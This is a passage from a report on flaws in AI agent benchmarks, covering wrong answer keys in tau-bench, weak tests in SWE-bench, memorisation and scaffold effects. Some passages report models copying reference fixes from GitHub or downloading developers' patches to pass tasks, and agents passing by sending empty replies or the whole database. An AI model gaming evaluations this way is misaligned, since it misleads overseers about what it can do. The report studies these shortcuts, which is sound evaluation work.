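The original task thus rewarded agents for breaking the rule it was supposed to test. This error can reverse the ranking of two models, because it gives a point to a bad agent as well as taking a deserved point from a good one, as an ordinary flawed task does.

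There are several other kinds of error:

- The key contradicts the customer's wishes. One customer wants to use the gift card with the smallest balance first, and the key charges a different card.
- The key charges the customer for something free. In one case, it includes a fee for two bags that the customer is entitled to check at no cost.
- The key names the wrong people. After a group booking is split up, two of the new tickets are for passengers who don't match the instruction.
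- The key accepts only one of several correct results. In one booking, the customer could have either no checked bags or three free ones, but only the first passes.
- The key contains a pointless action. In a retail task about the same order as Mei Davis's water bottle, it exchanges an item for itself, although the policy requires a different version of the product.

The errors in tasks with several correct results stem from the benchmark's design, which allows only one right outcome per task. Cuadron and colleagues replaced some of the answer keys with lists of acceptable action sequences.

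The way the makers wrote the keys may explain some of these errors. Yao and colleagues say they could copy an agent's actions from a trial run and edit them, which was easier than writing a key from scratch. Any mistake by the agent that nobody noticed became part of the key. The same agent would then tend to pass the task in later trials, so a check of tasks with low success rates wouldn't catch the error.

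The corrections to eight of the 18 retail tasks should not affect the score. They only allow the same changes in another order, or replace or remove a lookup or a calculation. The final database should be the same, so the original grader would already have passed those runs. The other ten tasks are about 9% of the retail set, which fits the paper's estimate that annotation errors limit retail scores to around 92%.

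A few corrections are also debatable. In one airline task, a customer claims that somebody has already approved a cancellation by phone. The original key has the agent look up the reservation without changing it, while the corrected key has the agent cancel it. The original key may have been right, because an unverified claim is a natural way to test whether an agent can be talked into breaking the rules.

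### How much the repairs change the scores

The corrected benchmark is called tau-bench Verified. Cuadron and colleagues ran three models on both versions, without the safeguard their paper also tests. Each score is an average over three runs.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, repaired | Retail, original | Retail, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
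| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

After the repairs, GPT-5 gained 33.6 points on the airline tasks and went from last place to first among the three models. The original order was unreliable anyway, because the six-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 amounted to only nine runs out of 150. GPT-5 now leads Qwen3-Thinking by 20 points, a lead that did not appear in the original scores.

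GPT-5 may have gained so much because it follows the written policy more strictly than the other two models and so lost more points to answer keys that contradict the policy, but the scores alone can't confirm this. Besides correcting errors, the repairs added detail to the customers' instructions, which can make a task easier, and allowed additional outcomes. The 33.6 points are the combined effect of all these changes.

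In retail, scores rose by only 2.6 to 4.3 points for two of the models and by nine for Claude Sonnet 4, even though almost half of the instructions had lacked detail. A model can often still pass an underspecified task, because the customer may happen to say the right thing. The share of faulty tasks is therefore a poor estimate of the points a model loses.

Flawed tasks can also distort experiments that use the benchmark to test improvements to agents. Cuadron and colleagues tested a safeguard that includes asking the customer to confirm each change. It raised GPT-5's score by 17.3 points on the original airline tasks but by only 3.1 on the repaired ones. They say its gains are consistently larger on the repaired benchmark, but this isn't true of GPT-5 on the airline tasks or of Claude Sonnet 4 on the retail tasks.

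One possible explanation is that asking for confirmation helped GPT-5 cope with the unclear instructions and became less useful once they were clear.

### Removing the faulty tasks instead

The Princeton leaderboard that Kapoor and colleagues started includes *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which leaves out 24 of the 50 airline tasks. The reasons include wrong answer keys, keys that contradict the policy, ambiguous instructions and requests that are impossible because they refer to past dates.

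A second group, at Princeton, considered the problems serious enough to discard almost half of the domain. Its judgment is not fully independent of the Amazon audit, because Princeton lists that paper among its sources.

The leaderboard also publishes results for all 50 tasks, in Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*. Each version ranks 13 agents:

| | All 50 tasks | The 26 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
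| Highest score | 58.8% | 83.1% |
| Average score | 44.4% | 62.0% |
| Lowest score | 21.3% | 32.1% |

If both versions cover the same agents and runs, the agents averaged about 25% on the 24 excluded tasks. An average of 44.4% on 50 tasks is 22.2 successes, and 62.0% on 26 tasks is 16.1, which leaves 6.1 successes on the excluded tasks.

So the excluded tasks were much harder to pass, but not impossible. Some agents may have passed them by breaking the policy in the same way as the answer key. The gap between the best and worst agents is wider on the clean tasks, at 51 points compared with 37.5, which suggests that the faulty tasks made the agents look more alike.

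Removing tasks avoids arguments about how to correct them, but it leaves only 26, so each one accounts for almost four percentage points of the score. The remaining tasks may also be simpler than the excluded ones, since a complicated request gives the makers more chances to get the answer key wrong. That could partly explain the higher scores.

### Why the first review of failed runs looked so different

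Yao and colleagues had found few problems when they examined failed runs themselves. They traced four of GPT-4o's 40 retail failures to the simulated customer's instructions, which they then corrected. For the airline tasks, they sampled 50 failed runs for each of four ways of prompting the simulated customer. They attributed only 2% to 4% of these failures to the customer and at least 88% to the agent.

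These figures are compatible with the finding that about half of the airline tasks are faulty, because the two reviews checked different things. The first checked whether the simulated customer made a mistake during the conversation. When the answer key is wrong, a run can fail even if the customer makes no mistakes and the agent follows the policy. A reviewer who trusts the key will record that failure as the agent's error.

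That probably happened often. The 24 tasks that Princeton excludes make up 48% of the airline domain, and agents fail them more often than the rest, so a random sample of 50 failed airline runs should include about 25 or more from those tasks. Not all of those failures were due to a fault in the task, but probably more than one or two were.

The low figure still suggests that the language model playing the customer usually stuck to its instructions, but it is not evidence that the instructions and answer keys were correct.

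### Corrections in tau3-bench and faults in the tools

According to Cuadron and colleagues, tau2-bench inherited the faulty airline and retail tasks when it came out in June 2025. Sierra corrected them in tau3-bench in March 2026, making more than 75 fixes according to the project's documentation. The fixes remove wrong actions from the answer keys, clarify instructions, correct impossible conditions and specify what the simulated customer should do if a first choice isn't available.

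Sierra, which made the benchmark, says that many of the fixes came from the Amazon audit and that Anthropic contributed several others. Airline and retail scores from before March 2026 generally reflect the uncorrected tasks, unless the evaluator used a repaired set.

Even with a corrected answer key, the grader can misjudge a run. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 runs on four tool-use benchmarks, including the retail domain of tau2-bench. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 runs (18.5%). The grader had failed some correct runs and passed some incomplete ones.

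That rate covers all four benchmarks together, and two of them use a language model as the judge, so the rate for tau2-bench alone may not be close to it. Vaghasiya and colleagues also tested only one model on each benchmark, and they promote their own benchmark as an alternative. But some of the faults they describe fit tau-bench's design. For example, tau-bench searches the agent's messages for an exact string, so an agent that tells the customer a correct sum in an unexpected format can fail.

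The simulated tools can contain errors too. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes an audit of 34 tools for write actions in four benchmarks, which confirmed seven defects, two of them in tau2-bench. One of the two lets the telecom tool add mobile data to a customer's line even when the line is suspended. In test runs built to trigger this defect, the grader gave credit every time an agent added data to a suspended line, and it failed the same runs when the auditors repaired the tool.

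This defect probably has little effect on published scores, because none of the correct solutions in the answer keys trigger it. It would matter if an agent added data to a suspended line by mistake, since the tool would report success instead of an error.

### DS-1000: checking the grader's verdicts by hand

DS-1000 is the only one of the four benchmarks whose makers published rates for both kinds of grading error, accepting wrong solutions and rejecting correct ones. Lai and colleagues first tested their grader by requiring it to reject every program they knew to be wrong, including correct solutions to altered versions of the same problem. For example, if one version asks for the largest value and another for the smallest, the grader must reject the first version's solution when it is submitted for the second.

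They then picked ten problems from each of the seven libraries and had Codex-002 answer each problem 40 times. To get a wider variety of answers, they let the model choose its words more randomly than in the main experiments. This produced 2,800 answers, and they compared the grader's verdicts with their own:

- 1.8% of the answers that the grader accepted were wrong.
- 0.5% of the answers that it rejected were correct.
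- In 5.7% of the problems, or four of the 70, the grader accepted at least one wrong answer.
- In 5.7% of the problems, again four, it rejected at least one correct answer.

The rates for problems are higher because a problem counts if even one of its 40 answers gets a wrong verdict. Lai and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 60% of the problems in APPS, a competition programming benchmark, accepted at least one wrong answer. The gap is large, though the models and methods differed.

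On this evidence, the grader's errors barely affected Codex-002's score. If the grader accepted 400 of 1,000 answers, about seven of those would be wrong, and about three of the 600 it rejected would be correct. The true score would then be about 39.6% instead of 40%.

The two rates for answers don't carry over to a better model, because they depend on how many right and wrong answers the model gives. In the example, the grader rejects three of the model's 396 correct answers (about 0.8%) and accepts seven of its 604 wrong answers (about 1.2%).

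Now suppose the same grader, with the same error rates, marks a model that gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. It would reject about seven correct answers and accept about one wrong one. The share of accepted answers that are wrong would fall to about 0.1%. But the grader would reject only about 106 answers in total, so the share of rejected answers that are correct would rise from 0.5% to more than 6%.

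Even this calculation may overstate how well the grader works. A strong model may solve problems in ways the makers didn't foresee, or make subtler mistakes that one or two test cases miss. The sample of problems is also small, and it gives each library equal weight, although Pandas has more than six times as many problems as TensorFlow. Somebody would have to repeat the review with current models' answers to find out how well the grader works for them.

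### Toolathlon: careful checks, but no outside audit

Toolathlon's team spent far more time on each task. After contributors had written the tasks, experienced team members revised them to make sure they were correct, solvable and unambiguous. Li and colleagues estimate that each round of checking took about five hours per task. One round for all 108 tasks would take about 540 hours, almost half the time the DS-1000 team spent on its whole benchmark of 1,000 problems. The Toolathlon team then checked the full set again and fixed more errors before the final experiments.

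These hours show that the makers took the problem seriously, but not how many errors they missed. No independent audit of the tasks appears to have been published by December 2026. Vaghasiya and colleagues built software for their reviews that can run Toolathlon, but they didn't include the benchmark in their audit. A revised version of the tasks exists, and Anthropic found a few faulty grading scripts while running its own models. A developer that finds faults this way will probably miss some that a systematic review would find.

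An outside review would be especially useful for Toolathlon because its requests deliberately leave out details. People who already know the intended answer can't easily judge whether the clues are sufficient. A better test would be to give the tasks to people who haven't seen the answer keys and check whether they reach the same result.

Even a few errors would matter for current models. Claude Opus 5 scored 80.6% on the revised tasks, which is equivalent to failing about 21 of them. If the scripts for five tasks always rejected correct work, those tasks would account for almost a quarter of the failures.

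## Passing without the skill: empty answers, weak tests and memorised solutions

An agent can also pass a task without having the skill the task is meant to test. Reviews that start from failed runs rarely uncover this. Researchers have looked for such passes by submitting empty answers, writing extra tests for patches that had already passed, and altering problems to see whether a model was solving them or recalling the answers.

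### An agent that does nothing

Zhu and colleagues tested tau-bench with an agent that only returns empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6% of the retail tasks (about seven of 115). GPT-4o, the best model in the original airline experiments, passed 35.2% of the airline tasks.

The empty agent passes tasks in which the right response is to refuse and leave the database unchanged. Suppose a customer wants to change a ticket that doesn't allow changes:

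| What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|
| Looks up the ticket, finds the rule and explains why it must refuse | Pass |
| Refuses without looking anything up | Pass |
| Sends an empty message | Pass |
| Changes the ticket | Fail |

This is a failure of task validity, since an agent can pass without reading either the policy or the database.

An agent can earn through skill some of the 38 points that the empty agent gets on airline tasks. GPT-4o passed 17.6 tasks on average, fewer than the empty agent, so it must have failed some tasks that it could have passed by doing nothing. It probably made changes that the policy forbids. An agent that keeps refusing an insistent customer has shown some skill, but the grader gives the empty agent the same credit. Reports should therefore give the empty agent's score beside any airline score, or separate results for tasks that require a refusal and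 tasks that require a change.

The text search for required facts has a similar weakness. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could pass another 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks by sending the customer the entire database.

The later versions probably still have this weakness in these two domains. Tau2-bench still has tasks that end in a refusal, and the fixes Sierra describes for tau3-bench correct the answer keys and instructions without requiring the agent to explain itself. Some corrections may help the empty agent. For example, it would have failed the delayed-flight task when the key included a $150 certificate, but it can pass now that the key leaves the database unchanged.

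An agent that does nothing is less likely to pass in tau-bench's newer domains. In telecom, the customer typically starts with a phone that doesn't work, so an agent that does nothing fails. An empty answer can't pass any SWE-bench task, because every task has at least one test that fails on the original code.

### Wrong patches that pass SWE-bench Verified

A wrong patch can still pass if the developers' tests don't cover the mistake. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for such patches by having GPT-4o write more tests. They ran these tests on the gold patch and on leaderboard systems' patches that had passed the original tests. When a system's patch behaved differently from the gold patch, two of the researchers examined the case by hand.

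In one task, a function that fits a curve to data must handle missing values in x and y. The original test covers only the case where both have missing values. One agent's patch removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. The patch passed the test, but it would raise an error on data with a missing value only in x.

The researchers found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks (5.2%). The new tests rejected 92 of the 584 patches that had passed the original tests for these tasks.

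They also found a fault in the program that reads the test results. Some tests print their name and result on separate lines, and the program sometimes recorded a line of description as the test's name. Correcting this exposed 79 wrong patches. Some patches were affected by both problems, and counting those only once gives a total of 169.

These corrections changed 11 of the 45 ranks (24.4%) on the December 2024 leaderboard, though Zhu and colleagues describe the change as 24% of the top 50 positions. The scores moved much less, but a few wrong patches are enough to reorder systems with similar scores. The leading system fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and the runner-up from 54.2% to 53.6%, which left them tied.

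### Comparing passing patches with the gold patch

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 passing patches from three systems. They first ran all the developers' test files, including those the official grader skips. The full set of tests showed that 68 patches (7.8%) had broken something elsewhere in the project, and lowered the systems' scores by 4.5 percentage points on average.

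They then had a small language model, GPT-4o mini, write tests designed to pass with one patch and fail with the other. They ran each test 20 times per patch to exclude tests with unstable results. Of the passing patches, 260 (29.6%) behaved differently from the gold patch in at least one test.

One of these patches was for SymPy. A user had reported that, with automatic evaluation off, the program rejected an ordinary point with a false error about imaginary coordinates. The gold patch corrects the check for imaginary numbers, while the agent's patch skips it whenever evaluation is off. This removes the reported error, but the program then also accepts points that do have imaginary coordinates.

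A difference in behaviour isn't always a mistake, because an issue may leave some cases open. The researchers therefore reviewed a sample of 77 of the 260 patches by hand:

- 22 were certainly wrong.
- 4 were correct.
- 51 were uncertain, mostly for lack of a clear requirement to judge them against.

Wang and colleagues estimate from this sample and the developers' tests that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates the three systems' scores by just over six percentage points. The true figure could be higher because they counted none of the uncertain patches as wrong.

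In 27% of the sampled cases, the agent made a change that the developers hadn't, such as handling an extra kind of input. In only 5% of cases, it left out a change that they had made. Extra changes are a problem for this kind of grading because the developers wrote their tests for their own change and had no reason to anticipate others.

### Tests designed to catch plausible mistakes

The largest estimate comes from *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-5 to write tests for code that the gold patch affects but the original tests never run. GPT-5 then wrote subtly wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and more tests to reject those patches. The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading systems on the leaderboard at the end of 2025.

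The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the system that held it dropped to fifth place.

| Study | Passing patches that were wrong | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, three systems | About 11% (estimate) | Just over 6 points |
| *SWE-ABS*, 30 systems | 19.8% | 14.6 points |
| The *UTBoost* tests, on the same 30 systems | 1.0% | 0.7 points |

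The last two rows cover the same patches, so the difference between them comes entirely from the tests. A study may therefore report few wrong patches only because its tests missed the others.

But stricter tests can reject correct work. *SWE-ABS* checked its tests by hand and found that those for 53 tasks required details specific to the gold patch. It corrected these tests before calculating its main results. Excluding the 53 tasks instead would still mean rejecting 1,683 patches, about 15%.

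Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. One Django task is to change how the program passes a database password to another program. The gold patch also converts the password to text, which matters only if somebody has set it as a number. The new test rejects 25 patches that don't do this. Omitting the conversion is a real bug, but the issue, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention numeric passwords. In other tasks, OpenAI's reviewers objected to tests for unstated requirements.

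Probably between a tenth and a fifth of passing patches are wrong. The lower figure covers only clear errors in a sample from older systems, while the higher one probably includes some patches that a maintainer would accept.

### Answers within the agent's reach

Sometimes an agent passes because it has access to the answer. Princeton's leaderboard used to include a "few-shot" scaffold for tau-bench, which put worked examples in the prompt. The examples file turned out to include tasks from the test itself. According to the leaderboard page, *TAU-bench Airline*, Princeton removed all the scaffold's results on December 8, 2025. The mistake was in the scaffold, so the models that ran in it weren't to blame for the affected scores.

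Agents can also look up the answers. SWE-bench and its successor, SWE-bench Pro, use public projects whose fixes are online, and both at some point supplied repositories whose history contained the fix. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. With GitHub blocked, the model passed only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 are almost 16% of the benchmark's 731 tasks.

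The same figures show that the model could solve about two-thirds of these tasks without help, so copying a fix doesn't prove that it couldn't solve the task. When another team blocked access to the fixes, 186 of a model's passes became failures, while only 15 failures became passes. Ordinary variation between runs would produce some changes both ways, so the block probably caused most of the 186.

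Other shortcuts involve the grader. If it runs in the environment the agent has just used, changes outside the patch can affect the result. Dan and colleagues now apply each patch to a fresh copy of the project before grading it, and they block the agent's network access except to the model.

### Changing a problem to test memory

Contamination means that a benchmark's problems or answers were in the model's training data. Blocking network access doesn't stop a model from using answers it has memorised.

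Lai and colleagues tested for memorisation while building DS-1000. They took 20 problems from numpy-100, a set of NumPy exercises whose solutions people have copied thousands of times on GitHub, and reworded each problem or changed its meaning without making it harder. They made the same kinds of changes to part of DS-1000.

| Codex-002 | Before rewording | After rewording | Before changing the meaning | After changing the meaning |
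|---|---|---|---|---|
| numpy-100 | 72.5% | 50.8% | 72.5% | 23.6% |
| DS-1000 | 53.2% | 49.8% | 47.2% | 38.2% |

(The two starting scores for DS-1000 differ because the researchers altered different problems in each way.)

The fall from 72.5% to 23.6% suggests that Codex-002 had memorised many of the numpy-100 solutions. The wrong answers are stronger evidence, because in 36% of cases the model still gave the solution to the original problem after the meaning had changed. Greater difficulty alone is unlikely to explain that mistake.

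On DS-1000, the drop was only 9.0 points. Lai and colleagues think Codex-002 had also memorised some StackOverflow answers, but fewer, because those answers appear less often online. The drop ranged from 3.6 points for Pandas to 34.6 for PyTorch, although the PyTorch figure is based on just 11 altered problems.

On DS-1000's harder rewrites, the score fell 25.8 points, from 46.8% to 21.0%. This much larger drop is weaker evidence of memorisation, because the added difficulty would also lower the score of a model that had never seen the originals.

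These experiments used a model from 2022. The altered problems and their solutions have been public since then, so newer models may have memorised those as well.

### What OpenAI's probe found

In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI tested whether models from three developers could recall SWE-bench Verified tasks. For each task, GPT-5 received the ID, the issue, the gold patch and the tests, and had 15 turns to question another model and draw out what it had memorised. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each answer revealed. Another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away, and people reviewed the strongest cases before OpenAI published them.

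The published examples are:

- GPT-5.2 received a task ID and part of the issue's title, and reproduced the lines that the gold patch adds, including the right file and function.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function behind an Astropy fix and quoted the affected code, with its comment, word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash recalled the issue and the patch for the Django username task from the ID alone.

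The Astropy example is weaker than the other two because the gold patch deletes the lines that Claude Opus 4.5 quoted. Those lines were already in the old code, so the model could have learned them from an ordinary copy of Astropy without seeing the fix. An agent working on the task would also find them in the repository.

OpenAI concludes that every model it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training. It published examples but not the number of tasks each model could recall, so the probe doesn't show how many points memory adds to a score. Reciting a fix also doesn't prove that the model needed to remember it to solve the task. The Django username task, for example, is easy enough that a strong model would probably solve it without having seen the fix.

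GPT-5.2 solved 31 almost impossible tasks, 6.2% of the benchmark, and these are better evidence that memory can affect the result. In one, the hidden tests require a new Django setting called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a setting with this name around version 4.1, and it then added the setting.

This is knowledge of Django's history, which an experienced Django developer might also have. Using it gives the model an advantage that it wouldn't have on a company's private code, though it isn't cheating. The example also shows how contamination can hide an unfair test, since the task looks solvable once one model supplies the missing detail from its training data.

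### Why a lower score on new tasks doesn't measure memory

One way to check whether memory raises scores on old tasks is to try new ones. SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI released in 2025, has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. The projects use strict open-source licences, which may discourage companies from training on the code.

When SWE-bench Pro was released, the leading scores on it were about 23%, while comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified, according to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). *SWE-ABS* reports that by the end of 2025 the best scores were 45.9% on Pro and 78.8% on Verified.

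This 33-point gap does not by itself show memorisation, because SWE-bench Pro also requires larger repairs. Its reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files, whereas the median reference solution in SWE-bench Verified changes seven lines. A model that had memorised nothing would produce the same gap if it could make 79% of small repairs but only 46% of large ones. *Why machines will still not rule the world* gives the same warning, although it treats the contrast as striking evidence of contamination.

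A fair test of memorisation has to keep the difficulty the same and change only whether the model could have seen the answer. Lai and colleagues did this by altering problems without making them harder. Another way is to compare a model's scores on issues of similar size from the same projects, some from before its training data ends and some from after. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench could supply the later issues, because they keep collecting new ones. But if those issues come from different projects or need larger changes, a lower total score on either set could, as with SWE-bench Pro, reflect harder issues or the lack of memorised answers.

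OpenAI's probe is more direct evidence that SWE-bench Pro was less contaminated. It found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete gold patch. But the probe dates from February 2026, and the tasks have had more time to enter the training data of models trained since then.

### The standing of SWE-bench Pro in late 2026

OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after finding that roughly 30% of its tasks were broken. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) gives the two figures behind this estimate, 27.4% from an automated review and 34.1% from human reviewers. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the project history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of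 popular AI coding test is broken*.

Researchers have since produced several repaired versions. *One to More, More to One* (2026) uses 618 of the tasks and leaves out 113 with documented faults. SWE-Bench Pro Verified revises 102 tasks, 75 of them because the tests required details that the tasks didn't specify.

SWE-Bench Pro V2, which Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI released in October 2026, goes furthest. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspected faults. They kept a corrected instruction only if an engineer who hadn't seen the original task or its solution could work from the new text alone and write a solution that passed the hidden tests.

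The 480 repaired or discarded tasks are 66% of the original set, but the share of wrong verdicts may have been smaller. For 223 of them, the only task-specific change was to files used in grading, such as a script that had run far more tests than necessary. Many of these tasks may have been graded correctly before the change.

Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the V2 tasks, and Claude Haiku 5.5, the weakest of the 11 systems tested, solves 87.2%. These scores aren't comparable with the 45.9% from 2025. The models are newer, and V2 leaves out many faulty tasks and adds missing requirements to the instructions of 119 others, which makes those 119 easier to pass.

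V2 may also still accept wrong patches. Its makers discarded 33 tasks with inadequate tests, including one where a cache that never stored anything could pass. They repaired only one such task because the engineers didn't write new tests. In *SWE-ABS*, stricter tests lowered scores on a sample of 150 original SWE-bench Pro tasks by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified. If many of those weak tests remain in V2, some of the patches behind the 99.4% are probably wrong.

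## The same model under different scaffolds and settings

A score depends on the software around the model as well as on the tasks and answer keys, and the size of the software's effect varies with the benchmark, the model and the setting. Current strong models score about the same on SWE-bench Verified in three common scaffolds, but on tau-bench, replacing the model that plays the customer has changed one agent's score by more than 20 points.

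### Minimal and elaborate scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified

One of the simplest scaffolds in wide use is mini-SWE-agent. It gives the model a single tool, a shell in which it can type commands, and leaves the rest to the model. Other scaffolds add tools for searching and editing files, longer instructions and ways to shorten the history. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects SWE-bench Verified scores for the same models in both kinds:

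| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Open-source scaffolds with more tools | The developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 63.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 70.4% and 72.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | – | 76.2% |

The best open-source scaffold almost matched Anthropic's own for both Claude models. The gap between the minimal scaffold and the developer's own fell from 10.9 points for the oldest model to 2.0 for the newest. Newer models may need less help navigating a repository, but three models from two companies are weak evidence of a trend. The scores also come from different teams, whose runs may have differed in other ways.

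Epoch AI reports larger effects from changing the scaffold, up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. In its review of the benchmark, Epoch AI concluded that performance depends as much on the scaffold as on the model's ability.

The public leaderboard shows even wider gaps. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 submissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 33.6% to 63.4% across nine scaffolds. Among models with at least two scaffolds, the median range was 15.6 points.

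These submissions weren't a controlled experiment, though, because teams entered at different times and put in different amounts of work. An agent listed as epam-ai-run scored 39.6%, 55.4% and 62.8% in three submissions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a scaffold's name doesn't identify the software that ran. The better scaffold also depended on the model. epam-ai-run did better than Agentless with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but worse with GPT-4o.

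### An experiment with seven models and three scaffolds

Liu and Han (2026) ran a controlled version of the comparison in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, testing seven models in mini-SWE-agent and two full products, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode. They also reran many of the combinations unchanged to see how much scores vary between identical runs.

All seven models attempted the 45 tasks that reviewers had expected to take more than an hour. Four also attempted most of the remaining tasks. The table shows the first run of each combination on those remaining tasks:

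| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7% | 82.9% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 70.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5% | 66.6% | 69.7% |

No scaffold was consistently best. The four models' average scores in Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points, even though Claude Code is a large commercial product and mini-SWE-agent has a single tool. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about two points higher in Claude Code on these tasks, but the difference could be due to chance. On the 45 longer tasks, it passed 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

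A scaffold can add little to a score near 95%, but that can't explain the whole result. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash could have gained 17 points on the shorter tasks, and its scores were still almost identical.

On the longer tasks, changing the scaffold changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the set-up unchanged. Changing the model changed the outcome of 26%.

The clearest exception is Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. Each scaffold limits the length of a single response. When a response reaches this limit, Claude Code asks the model to continue but OpenCode doesn't, which probably explains the lower score. In OpenCode, 34 runs ended this way and 33 of them failed. When Liu and Han repeated the affected tasks with a higher limit, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. That fits the explanation, although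 chance could also produce a rise of this size.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode did better than mini-SWE-agent. It passed 27 of the 45 longer tasks in each of the two runs, while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20. The same scaffold can therefore lower one model's score by nine points and raise another's by 14, so adding or subtracting a fixed number of points for each scaffold cannot correct a leaderboard.

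These results also change how the older comparisons look, since all three scaffolds are mature products, whereas the leaderboard includes early experiments from 2023 and 2024. How a team connects a scaffold to the benchmark can matter more than the scaffold itself. Liu and Han cite a study on another coding benchmark in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

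By September 2026, models could score very high on SWE-bench Verified with a minimal scaffold. The top three models in Vals AI's archived results scored between 96.2% and 97.0%, all using mini-SWE-agent.

### The effect on cost

Scaffolds can differ far more in cost than in score. Liu and Han ran GLM-5.3-Flash on the 45 longer tasks and paid 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. Claude Code solved 41 tasks in 90 attempts and OpenCode solved 36, a difference that could be due to chance.

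Some of the tokens go to the instructions and tool descriptions that the scaffold sends with every step. These take up 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and only 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But a scaffold with shorter instructions doesn't always use fewer tokens overall. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps per task in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. Each step sends the whole history again, so mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens because of its extra steps.

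Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern on SWE-Bench Pro V2. They ran three open models in three scaffolds and estimated how much of the variation in outcomes each factor explained. The task accounted for 32%, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. The model's share is small partly because the three models were fairly similar in strength. Despite the scaffold's small share, one model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in the Pi scaffold than in the other two. Another, Kimi K3, used half as many tokens per solved task in Pi as in mini-SWE-agent.

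### Memory, token limits and internet access

A scaffold has more influence when the model is running out of room in its context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. An agent that reads many files can fill the window.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of a scaffold, with the context window limited to 20,480 tokens and each attempt to eight minutes. The first kept the full conversation. The second shortened old tool results as the window filled up and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. The model solved 43 of 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks with the first version and 72 with the second. Three other models also improved with the same changes.

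That window is small for a coding agent, so the result is weak evidence about models with larger windows. Liu and Han found that Qwen3.8-27B ran out of space in 11 of 45 attempts at the longer tasks when it used mini-SWE-agent, which never shortens the history. Most of those attempts were at tasks the model also failed in the other two scaffolds, so a larger window might not have helped.

Evaluators change these settings over time. On February 12, 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, its token limits and the environments in which agents work. It reports on its SWE-bench Verified page that scores improved significantly, but doesn't give the scores before and after. Readers also can't tell which of the three changes helped. Epoch AI re-ran important models, and its default graph now leaves out the older results.

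The current limits are generous, at two million tokens of new text per task and 20 million tokens that the model has already processed. After each turn, the scaffold reports to the model how much remains. Epoch AI still uses 484 of the 500 tasks. The 16 missing tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 points, if a model solved all of the others and none of these.

Internet access can matter much more. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents could use the web, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the developers' fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the agents' network access to everything except the model.

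### How a tau-bench agent calls its tools

Most current models have a built-in format for tool calls. A scaffold can use this format or ask the model to write each call as ordinary text. Two text methods are Act, in which the model writes only the action, and ReAct, in which it writes its reasoning before the action.

In their original experiments, Yao and colleagues found that the best models consistently scored higher on retail tasks with the built-in format than with either text method, ReAct or Act. ReAct scored higher than Act. Adding a "think" function to the built-in format, so that the model could write down its reasoning between actions, didn't raise scores. They suspected that the models hadn't been trained in this kind of reasoning, so the result may not apply to newer models that have.

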